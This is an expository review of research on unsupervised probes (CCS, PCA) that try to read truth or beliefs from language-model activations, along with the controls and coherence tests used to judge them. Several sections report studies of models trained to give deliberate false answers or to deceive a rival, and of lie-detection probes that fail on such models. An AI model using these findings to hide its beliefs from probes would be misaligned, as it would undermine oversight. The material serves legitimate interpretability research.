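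They tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, replacing "not" changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, while switching between the negated and the mixed datasets changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The smaller models showed hardly any difference between the real and control data, but few of their layers separated harmful from safe statements. In the smaller models, 19% of layers reached 62.5% accuracy, compared with 52.4% in the larger models.

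This is good evidence that the probes on larger models did not merely detect an extra word, since they could have detected "ttt" as easily as "not". Detecting "not" would not have helped much with accuracy, because the word appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. But the result doesn't show that the signals reflect knowledge the model truly encodes, as Sadiekh and colleagues conclude, because negation also reverses other properties of a sentence, including whether it is offensive and whether most people would agree with it. Their analysis also covers only models that had reached 62.5% accuracy somewhere, which leaves out cases where the probes were coherent about something else.

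The replacement also makes the sentence ungrammatical, so some of the change could come from unfamiliar text. Sadiekh and colleagues tried other meaningless strings and found that the results varied less in larger models. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, warns that it is sometimes impossible to remove the property of interest without changing the surface. It recommends several imperfect controls, with an exact statement of what each one removes. Here the control removes the meaning of "not", which is much narrower than the model's credence.

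### Controls that cannot fail

Some controls score at chance whatever the probe has found. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question about it. At the input layer, the last token of the prompt has the same representation however much of the video the model has seen, so a probe there must score exactly 0.500. They report this score as a check that the code works, but warn that the control "cannot fail" and is not evidence on its own.

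CCS has the same problem. In a model that adds no position information to its input vectors, every text ending in "Yes" has the same input-layer activation at the last token, so subtracting the group mean leaves only zeros. A researcher could report that CCS fails at the input layer and succeeds at layer 16, but it would fail at the input layer even if the layer 16 probe were tracking sentiment rather than credence.

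Random directions can have this defect too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses them to check a probe that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. Ten random directions scored about 0.5 on average at every layer of six models, and the paper concludes that the probe succeeds because of its trained direction, not some general property of the activations. But if the sign of each direction is left to chance, the expected score is 0.5 by symmetry, even if half the directions score 0.95 and the other half 0.05. The paper also reports narrow bands around the average, which are more informative because a wide spread would have shown that many directions separate the two kinds of text.

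Shuffling the labels also usually gives a predictable result. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way classification averaged 0.332 after shuffling, very close to the third expected from guessing. This control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but a probe that relied entirely on a surface cue would also fall to chance. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) trains probes on random vectors and subtracts their scores from those of probes trained on the real vectors, which removes whatever a probe gains by learning how common each label is. CCS trains without labels, so such a control would have chance accuracy by design.

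Ben-Ami and colleagues show why a control that should score at chance is still worth measuring. On one of their datasets, probes with shuffled labels scored 0.578, because the videos came from several sources with different proportions of positive examples and the probe could detect the source. They therefore compare the real score of 0.827 with 0.578 rather than 0.5. In another test, a control that should have scored 0.500 scored 0.069 when the two halves of a matched pair fell into different parts of the data split. A CCS evaluation that picked the better sign would report that 0.069 as 0.931.

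### A rival feature passes every control

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a control tests only the alternative explanation it was designed for. The controls for CCS were designed to detect coherence imposed by the probe's training, and a probe that reads the wrong feature of the model will usually pass them.

A probe that reads political leaning could pass all three controls, and Canavan and colleagues provide a realistic case. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method they tested, including CCS, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. A probe that read political leaning well would predict it better than random directions would. Its outputs would be coherent on matched pairs because, as Schouten and Bloem note, any yes-or-no feature should be expected to show this kind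 of consistency. They would lose that coherence on mismatched pairs, because the leaning of one statement does not determine the leaning of another. The probe would also fail on an untrained network, which has not learned to distinguish left-wing from right-wing statements.

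## Experiments that plant a rival feature in the text

A probe that reads political leaning can pass every control in the previous section because it reads something in the model. To detect such a probe, researchers need texts on which leaning and truth disagree. Farquhar and colleagues created this kind of disagreement by planting a rival feature unrelated to the right answer. They gave one version of the feature to a random half of the questions and another version to the rest, then trained probes without labels as usual. They scored each probe's answers against the truth and again against the planted feature. A probe that tracks truth perfectly gets 100% on the first score and about 50% on the second, while one that tracks the planted feature perfectly gets the reverse.

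### Random words at the end of the text

Most of these experiments used layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80. For each version of the text, Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights, and they reported results for all 50 instead of keeping only the one with the lowest loss.

In the first experiment, each text contained a film review and a sentence calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". The final word was "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well without this extra word, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when it was added. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy. The other CCS probes seem to have found neither feature.

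The outcome depended on which feature was more prominent. On DBpedia, a dataset for classifying short texts by topic, the right answer stood out more in Chinchilla's activations than the planted final word did. PCA and k-means still found the answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The planted words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, although some CCS probes still picked them up. On T5-11B, which lacks that fine-tuning, every unsupervised method performed at chance on DBpedia. A supervised probe could solve the task, so the activations held the answer along a direction, but not prominently enough for the unsupervised methods to find it.

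### How a probe can follow the last word and still have a low loss

Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only the word would have a high consistency term, like the detector for the letter "p" in the section on proofs. Sam Marks, who studies how language models represent truth, raised this objection in an online discussion of the experiment. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, answered that the probe detects a combination of the word and the label.

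To see how this works, code "Banana" and "positive" as 1, and "Shed" and "negative" as −1.

| Final word | Label | Word alone | Label alone, after subtracting group means | Word × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shed | positive | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shed | negative | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the group means removes the label, because the label is constant within each group. It leaves the product of word and label unchanged, because the product already averages zero in each group. The product also takes opposite values within each pair, as exact consistency requires. A probe that reads the product classifies every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative, and its loss can be as low as that of a probe for truth.

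Truth has the same structure. A text is true when its label matches the sentiment of the review, so its truth is the product of sentiment and label, a combination called an exclusive or (XOR). A commenter on Marks's *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) notes that CCS began from the idea that truth is a basic feature, although it is an XOR in contrast pairs.

A model that represents two features along two directions has to compute their XOR separately and store it along a third. Shah suggested that this may be worthwhile, because with all three directions a later layer can read off any yes-or-no function of the two features. It would be especially useful in text that ends in "Yes" or "No", where truth depends on both the question and the answer. Shah called this speculation and did not claim that it always holds. Marks found the general idea hard to believe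 and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah. They weaken the argument in the section on proofs that a model is unlikely to combine the presence of a letter "p" with the final "Yes" or "No". Models may represent many such combinations, and a linear probe can then follow them.

In the "Banana" experiment, the probe misidentified an existing feature rather than constructing one. Many runs found the same labelling of the reviews, the one that Farquhar and colleagues had planted. If the probe had merely fitted its training pairs, it could have produced any labelling, and separate runs would have produced different ones. PCA and k-means, which only pick out the largest differences in the activations, also found the planted labelling. Marks considers the possibility that models represent XORs as an accidental by-product of other computations. If so, the probe has found a pattern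 that the model computes but may never use.

### A character's opinion

The second experiment used a more realistic rival. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and said that everyone copies her answers. Alice's opinion, which was random, followed each review, and the last line began "I think it is". As the first section described, the probes tracked Alice's opinion. The effect was stronger than with "Banana" and "Shed", since the CCS runs no longer split into two groups. The choice of layer made little difference. Chinchilla and T5-11B showed a clear effect after a single mention of her opinion, but T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similarly clear one only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

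Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect only whether the last word repeats the "positive" or "negative" in the sentence about Alice, rather than tracking her opinion as such. The prompt's wording also leaves open that the probe reads the model's prediction of the next word. If everyone copies Alice, a good text predictor should predict her word after "I think it is", so such a probe would also report her opinion. The experiment shows that CCS can miss the sentiment of a review, but not that the model had its own verdict on what the last line should say and that the probe ignored it.

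The third experiment removed the repeated word. Each prompt began with three examples in which Alice chose between two topics for a short text. In one version she was always right, and in the other the prompt said that she opposes capitalism, and she gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. A new text followed, about a company in half of the cases. One prompt in each contrast pair ended by saying that Alice chose the first topic, and the other that she chose the second. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only texts on other topics, so they could see whether its answers were reversed for companies. Almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing relatively well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

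This seems to be the clearest case of a probe tracking a simulated character's view, but the statements in the contrast pair are about what Alice says, not about the topic of the text. If she refuses to say "company", the text in which she picks the other topic is probably the accurate one. The probes that matched her answers may therefore have classified the statements correctly. A better test would end with a claim about the topic itself, made by someone with no reason to copy Alice.

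The result also appeared in only one model. On T5-11B, CCS mostly learned to tell companies from other topics, and on T5-FLAN-XXL accuracy stayed high whatever Alice did. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on three other models and could not reproduce the effect. Farquhar's team also tested whether CCS would report mistaken beliefs, using a dataset of propositions that implied a political stance associated with those beliefs, but got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. There is therefore much better evidence that CCS finds prominent features than that it finds other people's beliefs.

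### Changing only the wording of the prompt

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the prompt instead of planting a feature. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using three prompts. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt first gave instructions to take the question literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" prompt attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the default prompt gave the lowest accuracy, especially with PCA and k-means. The pattern was less systematic on the two T5 models.

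Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such instructions. But the instructions might make the model evaluate the answers more carefully, which would leave more knowledge to detect. An experiment by Laurito and colleagues helps test this possibility. They used the same three prompts with Mistral 7B and CommonClaim, another dataset with many misconceptions, and also trained a supervised probe. Accuracy is in per cent.

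| Probe | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The supervised probe, which is trained with labels, extracted the information about truth equally well with every prompt. The instructions changed how prominent that information was compared with everything else in the activations. An unsupervised probe depends on that prominence, and nobody has a principled way to decide which prompt brings out the model's own view.

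### Plain statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann found failures without planting a feature or varying the prompt. Their nonlinear probes mostly detected negation at two of the three LLaMA 30b layers they examined. At the third, the probes reached a low loss in some other way but were no more accurate. Linear probes had losses of only 0.002 to 0.004 but classified just 53% to 56% of the statements correctly.

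These linear probes may have constructed a labelling that the model does not represent. Each activation in LLaMA 30b has 6,656 numbers, so by the earlier derivation a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of up to 3,329 pairs. One of the two sources of pairs contained only 550 negated statements. With so few, a low training loss is weak evidence that the model represents the labelling the probe found. The failure still indicates that truth was not prominent enough in these activations for training to find it first.

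Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that many properties besides truth are coherent. Take any statement x, and let W mean that x is widely believed. The laws of probability require

P(x and W) + P(not x, or not W) = 1

so "true and widely believed" has a complement, just as truth does. The same is true of "true or widely believed", and of any other property in place of W. They conclude that coherence cannot single out truth.

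The conclusion is right, but the equation does not quite describe what CCS checks. CCS compares a statement with its negation, not with "x is false or not widely believed". If a statement is true but few people have heard of it, neither it nor its negation is both true and widely believed. A probe for that property would output nearly 0 for both texts, so its consistency term would be close to 1. CCS therefore penalises this rival on obscure facts, but not on a dataset where people widely believe every true statement. Including true but little-known statements would be an easy way to exclude it. Those statements would not exclude the view of a character with a definite opinion on every question, because that view is coherent on every pair.

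### Removing a planted feature by clustering

If a planted word misleads CCS through its combination with the label, a better normalisation might remove that combination. Laurito and colleagues developed one:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. Truth and label take opposite values in the two texts, so they largely cancel, but the planted word remains.
2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm, which should put "Banana" pairs in one cluster and "Shed" pairs in another.
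3. Normalise each cluster separately, subtracting the mean of its "Yes" activations and the mean of its "No" activations and dividing by their standard deviations.
4. Train CCS or PCA on the result.

The table above shows why this can work. Within the "Banana" cluster, word × label equals 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" text, so subtracting the means removes it. Truth varies within each group, so it is not removed, although part of its variation is lost if a cluster is unbalanced. If a share q of a cluster's correct answers are yes, the remaining variance is 4q(1 − q) along a direction where truth takes the values 1 and −1. This is 1 for a balanced cluster, 0.36 when 90% of the answers are yes, and 0 when all of them are.

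For Mistral 7B on film reviews with random words, clustering raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A supervised probe reached 94%. When the prompts contained Alice's opinion instead, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%. Few of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral 7B had tracked Alice's opinion, so it had disrupted the probes more often than it had replaced sentiment as the feature they tracked. Her opinion had a stronger effect on some of the other models, though a weaker one than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

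These gains show that the sentiment of the reviews was available even though CCS failed on the original texts, and that a method without labels could recover much of it. Clustering made no difference to the prompt sensitivity described above, where there was no planted feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish the model's knowledge from that of a character the model simulates.

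### Rivals that occur in real data

"Banana" and "Shed" are unlikely to appear in real data, so Canavan and colleagues used rivals closer to those that practitioners might encounter. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school-level maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which was better. They then changed the problems in one of three ways, each unrelated to which solution was right:

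- The prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions.
- One solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- One solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

The professor's answer reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation shifted most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and changing the tense by at most 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is the most prominent of the three features to the model. Prominence would explain the ranking, but they inferred it from the size of the drops instead of measuring it separately, so the explanation is partly circular.

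They also tried Laurito and colleagues' clustering on the problems with the professor's answer, but it did little to improve either CCS or PCA. A likely reason is that the professor gave a different number for each problem, whereas the planted words came in two fixed versions, which are easy to separate into clusters. The rival feature was whether the professor's number matched the first solution or the second, and the averaged activations may not cluster visibly by such a relation. If so, clustering works best on the rivals that a researcher would notice most easily without it.

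The political statements in the previous section came from LIAR, a dataset of comments from a fact-checking website, in which factual correctness and political leaning were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about correctness, every method followed the leaning except those that combined many PCA directions. When the prompt was about whether a comment was left-wing, every method matched the leaning better than the correctness, as it should. In a similar test with online comments, almost every method's labels matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, whichever of the two the prompt was about.

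No one planted political leaning in these comments, so the result is more worrying than the results with random words. But it may reflect the model's limits as much as the probes'. Fact-checkers often need outside evidence to assess a politician's claim, and a model with 8 billion parameters may have no definite credence in many such claims, even though their political leaning is easy to recognise. Methods that only prompted the model failed in the same way. A fairer test of whether CCS misses a credence the model has would use only statements that the model demonstrably knows to be true or false.

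### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to give correct answers for "Alice" and systematic mistakes for "Bob", as in EleutherAI's tests. In the addition problems, for example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. Each of the resulting 96 models had learned both the correct answers and a rival set.

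A supervised probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts could recover the truth there almost as well as in Alice's, so the models still represented the right answer when they were giving the wrong one. The main test was harder. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. They scored each probe by how well it ranked true statements above false ones, and converted this score to a share of the possible improvement:

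(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to give Bob's answers set the floor, 0.53 on average, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, 0.87. CCS and PCA each recovered 0.54 of the gap, for a score of about 0.71. The best supervised probe recovered 0.75 of it.

Supervised probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers, but CCS and PCA rarely did. CCS and PCA probes that worked well in Alice's contexts usually worked in Bob's too. This is the best evidence for CCS from these experiments, because a probe for the model's next answer would have switched to Bob's answers. It suggests CCS tends to find a representation of truth that does not depend on who is speaking.

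The advantage mostly disappeared when Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the examples, including Bob's. CCS's share of the gap fell from 0.54 to 0.15, and PCA's from 0.54 to 0.36. CCS's share fell from 0.93 to 0.28 on review sentiment but stayed at 0.69 on one arithmetic task. The larger training set contained harder questions as well as Bob's contexts, so either could have caused the drop. The result is still a problem for CCS, because its main attraction is that researchers can train it on questions they cannot answer. CCS was also sensitive to wording. Its share on Mistral 7B fell from 0.67 to −0.01 when the questions came in a mixture of styles.

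In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to state the opposite of what they believed, after checking those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely instructed to lie. Cooney did not test CCS, but the result is a reason not to assume that Mallen and colleagues' findings extend to every model trained to answer falsely.

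### When truth and the prescribed answer cannot be told apart

In Alice's contexts, the true answer and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only there could learn either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated this problem in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and asks the model to report it to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play, and the model gave every rival in the evaluation a false answer.

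Jayabahu then trained a supervised probe for the secret bit on conversations with allies, and tested it on conversations with rivals. At the final layer it scored 0.006, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One could take this as a sign that the model had hidden or reversed the truth, but the training labels allow a simpler explanation:

1. With an ally, the prescribed answer equals the secret bit in every conversation, so labels for truth and labels for the prescribed answer are identical.
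2. Identical labels and activations give the same trained probe, whichever name the researcher uses for it.
3. With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the secret bit.
4. Reversing the labels turns a score of s into 1 − s. A probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu then trained a probe for truth on conversations with both allies and rivals, so that truth and the prescribed answer no longer coincided. It scored 1.000 on the same test conversations, so the information had already been available to the first probe. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled ones from rivals, so separating truth from the prescribed answer may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a variant where an instructed version of the model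 had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only at deeper layers, which makes simple copying less likely there.

Testing on more examples of the same kind does not reveal the ambiguity. In another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes for the secret bit were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

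The problem is worse for CCS because its training does not determine a sign. Truth and the prescribed answer are indistinguishable to a labelled probe when they always agree, but CCS also cannot separate them when they always disagree, since the two probes are then the same direction with opposite signs. Mixing conversations where they agree with ones where they disagree would separate the features, but CCS would still not favour truth as such, because both features are coherent. Training would favour whichever varied more. Jayabahu's mixed examples helped because they came with correct labels, which train the probe to follow truth. The drop that Mallen and colleagues saw when they trained CCS on everything is what one would expect if Bob's answers had become a second feature that CCS could find.

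### Are there only a few truth-like features?

Burns and colleagues did not need truth to be the only coherent feature. Burns argued that there would be only a few candidates, so researchers could list them and choose among them. Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, suggested that there might be many candidates, because language models can play many roles. Farquhar and colleagues agree with Huben, for the reasons given in the section on proofs.

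The findings about XORs mean that the number of possible rival features is very large. A model with 20 basic yes-or-no features has about a million XOR combinations of them, and if it represented even a small fraction of these, there would be too many to inspect. But most would vary too little for CCS or PCA to find. On any one dataset, the experiments usually turned up one or two serious rivals, such as a planted word, a stated opinion or political leaning. In that limited sense, Burns's reply holds up fairly well, and Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalues offer a way to list the rivals.

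The list of candidates changes with the dataset and the prompt. A sentence about Alice adds her beliefs as a candidate, and an instruction to avoid myths changes which candidate is most prominent. A model could represent thousands of people's beliefs but make each person's prominent only when the text makes them relevant. Experiments on role-play suggest that this matters in practice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the probes had to compare correct and incorrect answers from the same character. This shows that methods which seem to detect truth in ordinary text can fail once the model adopts another point of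 view, though it does not measure how many beliefs a model represents.

Even with a short list, researchers would still have to choose the right entry, which is the harder half of Burns's proposal. Labels can eliminate candidates, such as Bob's answers or political leaning, that disagree with known facts, but they cannot separate the model's credence from the view of a well-informed person it simulates. The two would agree on almost every question that researchers can check. Where they disagreed, researchers would need independent evidence of what the model believed, not just of what was true. Cooney tries to get such evidence by checking written reasoning, but this favours beliefs that a model puts into words, and a probe is most useful for beliefs that the model doesn't express.

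## Testing coherence that the probe was not trained to have

A probe can find the right direction and still give the wrong degree of belief, because requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one puts almost no constraint on how strong the belief is. A linear probe's weights can be written as θ = s·u, where u is a unit vector and s is a positive scale. If the activations for a statement and its negation have projections u·x of 1 and −1, the probe outputs sigmoid(s) and sigmoid(−s), which sum to one for every s.

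| Scale s | Output for projection 1 | Output for projection −1 | Consistency term | Confidence term (symmetric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.002 |

The same activation can stand for a weak belief or for near certainty, depending on the probe's scale. The consistency term does not distinguish between them, and the confidence term favors the extremes, as Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out. The final scale therefore depends on when training stops and on any penalty on large weights, both of which are unrelated to the model's beliefs. The scale can also be too small, which may be why Fry and colleagues got outputs near one half from a very accurate probe.

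The sigmoid is also a free choice, because any increasing function f with f(−z) = 1 − f(z) would satisfy the negation law. These functions all rank the outputs in the same order and map a projection of 0 to one half, but they can assign different probabilities to any other projection.

### Setting the scale with a three-way partition

A further law of probability can narrow the choice. Take three statements of which exactly one is true, such as "the home team wins", "the away team wins" and "the match is a draw". Coherent credences in the three sum to one. Suppose the model has no favourite and each statement has a projection of −1. The law then requires

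3 × sigmoid(−s) = 1

which holds only at s = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At a scale of 0.5 the three outputs sum to 1.13, and at a scale of 3 they sum to 0.14. With the scale at 0.69, a projection of 1 means a credence of ⅔, so all three readings in the table were wrong.

Testing a scale set on one partition requires a second partition. Suppose the statements about another match have projections of 1, −2 and −2. Their outputs sum to one at s ≈ 0.88, where they are 0.71, 0.15 and 0.15. At the first match's scale of 0.69 they sum to 1.07, so no single scale makes the outputs for both matches coherent. If a probe with one fixed scale came close to coherence on hundreds of new partitions, its training on negation could not explain the result. Partitions of different sizes would also test the choice of sigmoid, since coherence requires an output of 1/n for each of n equally favoured outcomes.

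The partition law constrains the scale best on questions where the model is unsure, and is less useful when one answer is a clear favourite. When exactly one of the three projections is positive, a very large scale pushes the outputs towards 1, 0 and 0, which sum to one. Adding the law to the CCS loss would therefore not prevent overconfidence by itself, because complete certainty satisfies both the law and the confidence term.

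### Confidence on questions without answers

Using Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues tested whether unsupervised methods give intermediate scores when a question has no correct answer. They mixed correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems with political claims, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They had rewritten these claims so that nobody could objectively mark them right or wrong. A good method would score the correct solutions high, the incorrect ones low and the political claims in between.

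Their measure compares how widely the two sets of scores spread:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G stands for the maths scores, P for the politics scores, and μ for the average of each set. The measure is 1 if every political claim gets the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets have the same distribution. Doubling all the scores quadruples every term and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the arbitrary scale of the scores doesn't affect the result.

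Relative confidence stayed below 60% for every unsupervised method and for methods that learned from labels on an easier task. Some of these methods still ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. If the maths and political scores have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means that the standard deviation of the maths scores is only 1.22 times that of the political scores. Rescaling the scores could not make such a probe both confident about arithmetic and undecided about politics.

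Relative confidence also falls when the average maths and political scores differ, which makes the CCS result harder to interpret. If the maths scores have a variance of 1 and every political claim gets the same score, two units from the maths average, relative confidence is only 33%, even though the method does not distinguish between the political claims. CCS scores tended to separate the maths examples from the political ones, which probably explains part of its low relative confidence. A method that repeatedly prompted the model with its own earlier answers was a clearer case of overconfidence, because it ranked the maths solutions well and also gave strong scores to political claims.

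These results are evidence against using the probes' outputs to flag questions that have no correct answer. They are weaker evidence that the outputs differ from the model's credences, because a model might accept some political claims and reject others, as people do. A probe trained with labels did much better, but Canavan and colleagues had trained it to output 0.5 for political claims, so it could have learned just to recognise the topic.

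### Held-out coherence

Coherence is more informative when the probe was not trained to have it. Researchers measure this held-out coherence by training a probe on one law, or on labels, and checking whether its outputs obey a different law on new statements. For example, a probe trained on negation could be tested on partitions, conjunctions or conditionals. If the coherence came from fitting the probe, there would be no reason for it to extend to these other laws.

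Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) show in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* why the choice of law matters. They took confidence estimates from a model's answers rather than from probes. In one method, the model stated its confidence. In another, they sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed on an answer as the confidence in it.

The model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 1. It came close to satisfying the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), with an average error of 0.06, because the product of two numbers near 1 is also near 1. But its confidence in all the different answers to a question should add up to 1, and the total was off by 5.1 on average, because the model stated confidence near 1 in several incompatible answers.

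The sampling method passed this second test automatically, since the shares of the 16 samples always sum to one. It did worse on laws that the arithmetic did not guarantee. Its average error on the product rule was 0.26. For 31% of two-step questions, it assigned more confidence to the whole question than to the second step alone, although answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right. With only 16 samples, chance must account for some of these violations. Like these shares, a CCS probe's averaged outputs sum to one by arithmetic.

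A violation does not show where the fault lies. As Matta and colleagues point out, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the method does not report them faithfully. Incoherent beliefs are a realistic possibility. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested the probability judgments of seven frontier models against the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

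Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models, and persistent incoherence was a sign that a judgment was wrong. If the incoherence comes from the models' credences, an accurate probe should reproduce it, and a perfectly coherent probe would be suspect.

Tests on compound statements do not always measure coherence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple statements and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". It counted a probe as generalising if it ranked true compounds above false ones more often than chance. A probe could rank every compound correctly and still be incoherent, for example by giving 0.6 to "Paris is in France" and 0.9 to "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy".

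### Conditional beliefs in twelve models

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested the coherence of supervised probes on a large scale. They wanted to know whether a model's belief survives when one combines it with other statements that the model does not reject. They used 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. The procedure had four steps:

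1. They trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."
2. They used a separate set of labelled statements to calibrate the probe, which then gave each statement three probabilities that summed to one.
3. They applied the probe to new statements and counted one as a belief if "true" had the highest probability, and as a disbelief if "false" did.
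4. They combined each belief P with every other statement x that was not a disbelief, wrote "Given x, P" and applied a second probe to that sentence.

The labels for the second probe came from a truth table. If x is true, or neither true nor false, the conditional has the same value as P. If x is false, the conditional is neither true nor false.

Let p stand for the probabilities of P, a for those of x and c for those of the conditional, with T, F and N for true, false and neither. Dies and colleagues prove that the nine numbers are coherent exactly when they satisfy four inequalities:

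- c_T ≤ p_T, because the conditional can be true only if P is true
- c_F ≤ p_F, because it can be false only if P is false
- c_N ≥ a_F, because it is neither whenever x is false
- c_N ≤ p_N + a_F, because it is neither only if P is neither or x is false

For every combination of model and domain, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, meaning that they satisfied all four inequalities. The second and fourth inequalities failed most often, so the conditional probe usually gave too much probability to "false" and "neither".

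Many of these violations were small, so Dies and colleagues also measured distance from coherence. They found the nearest coherent set of nine numbers and took the root mean square of the nine changes needed to reach it. The median distance across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words. A distance of 0.05 means that each number typically has to change by five percentage points.

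### Stability and resistance to challenge

Dies and colleagues used the same conditional probabilities to measure how stable each belief is. A belief's stability is the share of statements x for which c_T stays above the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words.

To test whether stability predicted behaviour, they matched beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the model's first answer had moved in either direction.

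The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. It included zero in the other 24, so most of the effects could not be established individually. A result of 30 out of 36 would be unlikely by chance if the combinations were independent, but they are not, because all the models judged statements from the same three collections.

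The result suggests that the conditional probe detects something about a belief that the belief's individual probability does not capture, though this may not be a relation between beliefs. An unfamiliar city name, for example, could both lower the conditional probe's outputs and make the model's belief less stable under pressure. The same statements tended to be unusually stable across different models, and Dies and colleagues acknowledge that features of the statements or of the shared method could explain this agreement.

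A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities, using a probe trained on "x and P", gave a weaker result. The less stable beliefs moved more in 26 of 36 combinations. Training the probe on "P and x" instead changed the estimates, although the two sentences are logically equivalent and coherent credences in them would be equal. Dies and colleagues caution that the difference may come from how a model represents word order, not from its beliefs.

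### What an uninformative probe would score

Even a probe that carries no information about the statements can improve on these seemingly small distances from coherence. Suppose a probe outputs one third for each of true, false and neither, whatever the statement. The four inequalities become ⅓ ≤ ⅓, ⅓ ≤ ⅓, ⅓ ≥ ⅓ and ⅓ ≤ ⅔. All four hold, so the probe's distance from coherence is zero on every pair.

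This kind of probe can still be calibrated. In the city data, about 38% of the statements are true, 38% are false and 24% are neither. The training conditionals covered the nine combinations of values equally, and the truth table makes two of the nine true, two false and five neither. Probes that learned only these frequencies would give true, false and neither probabilities of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24 for every statement, and 0.22, 0.22 and 0.56 for every conditional. These outputs would match the overall frequencies and satisfy all four inequalities.

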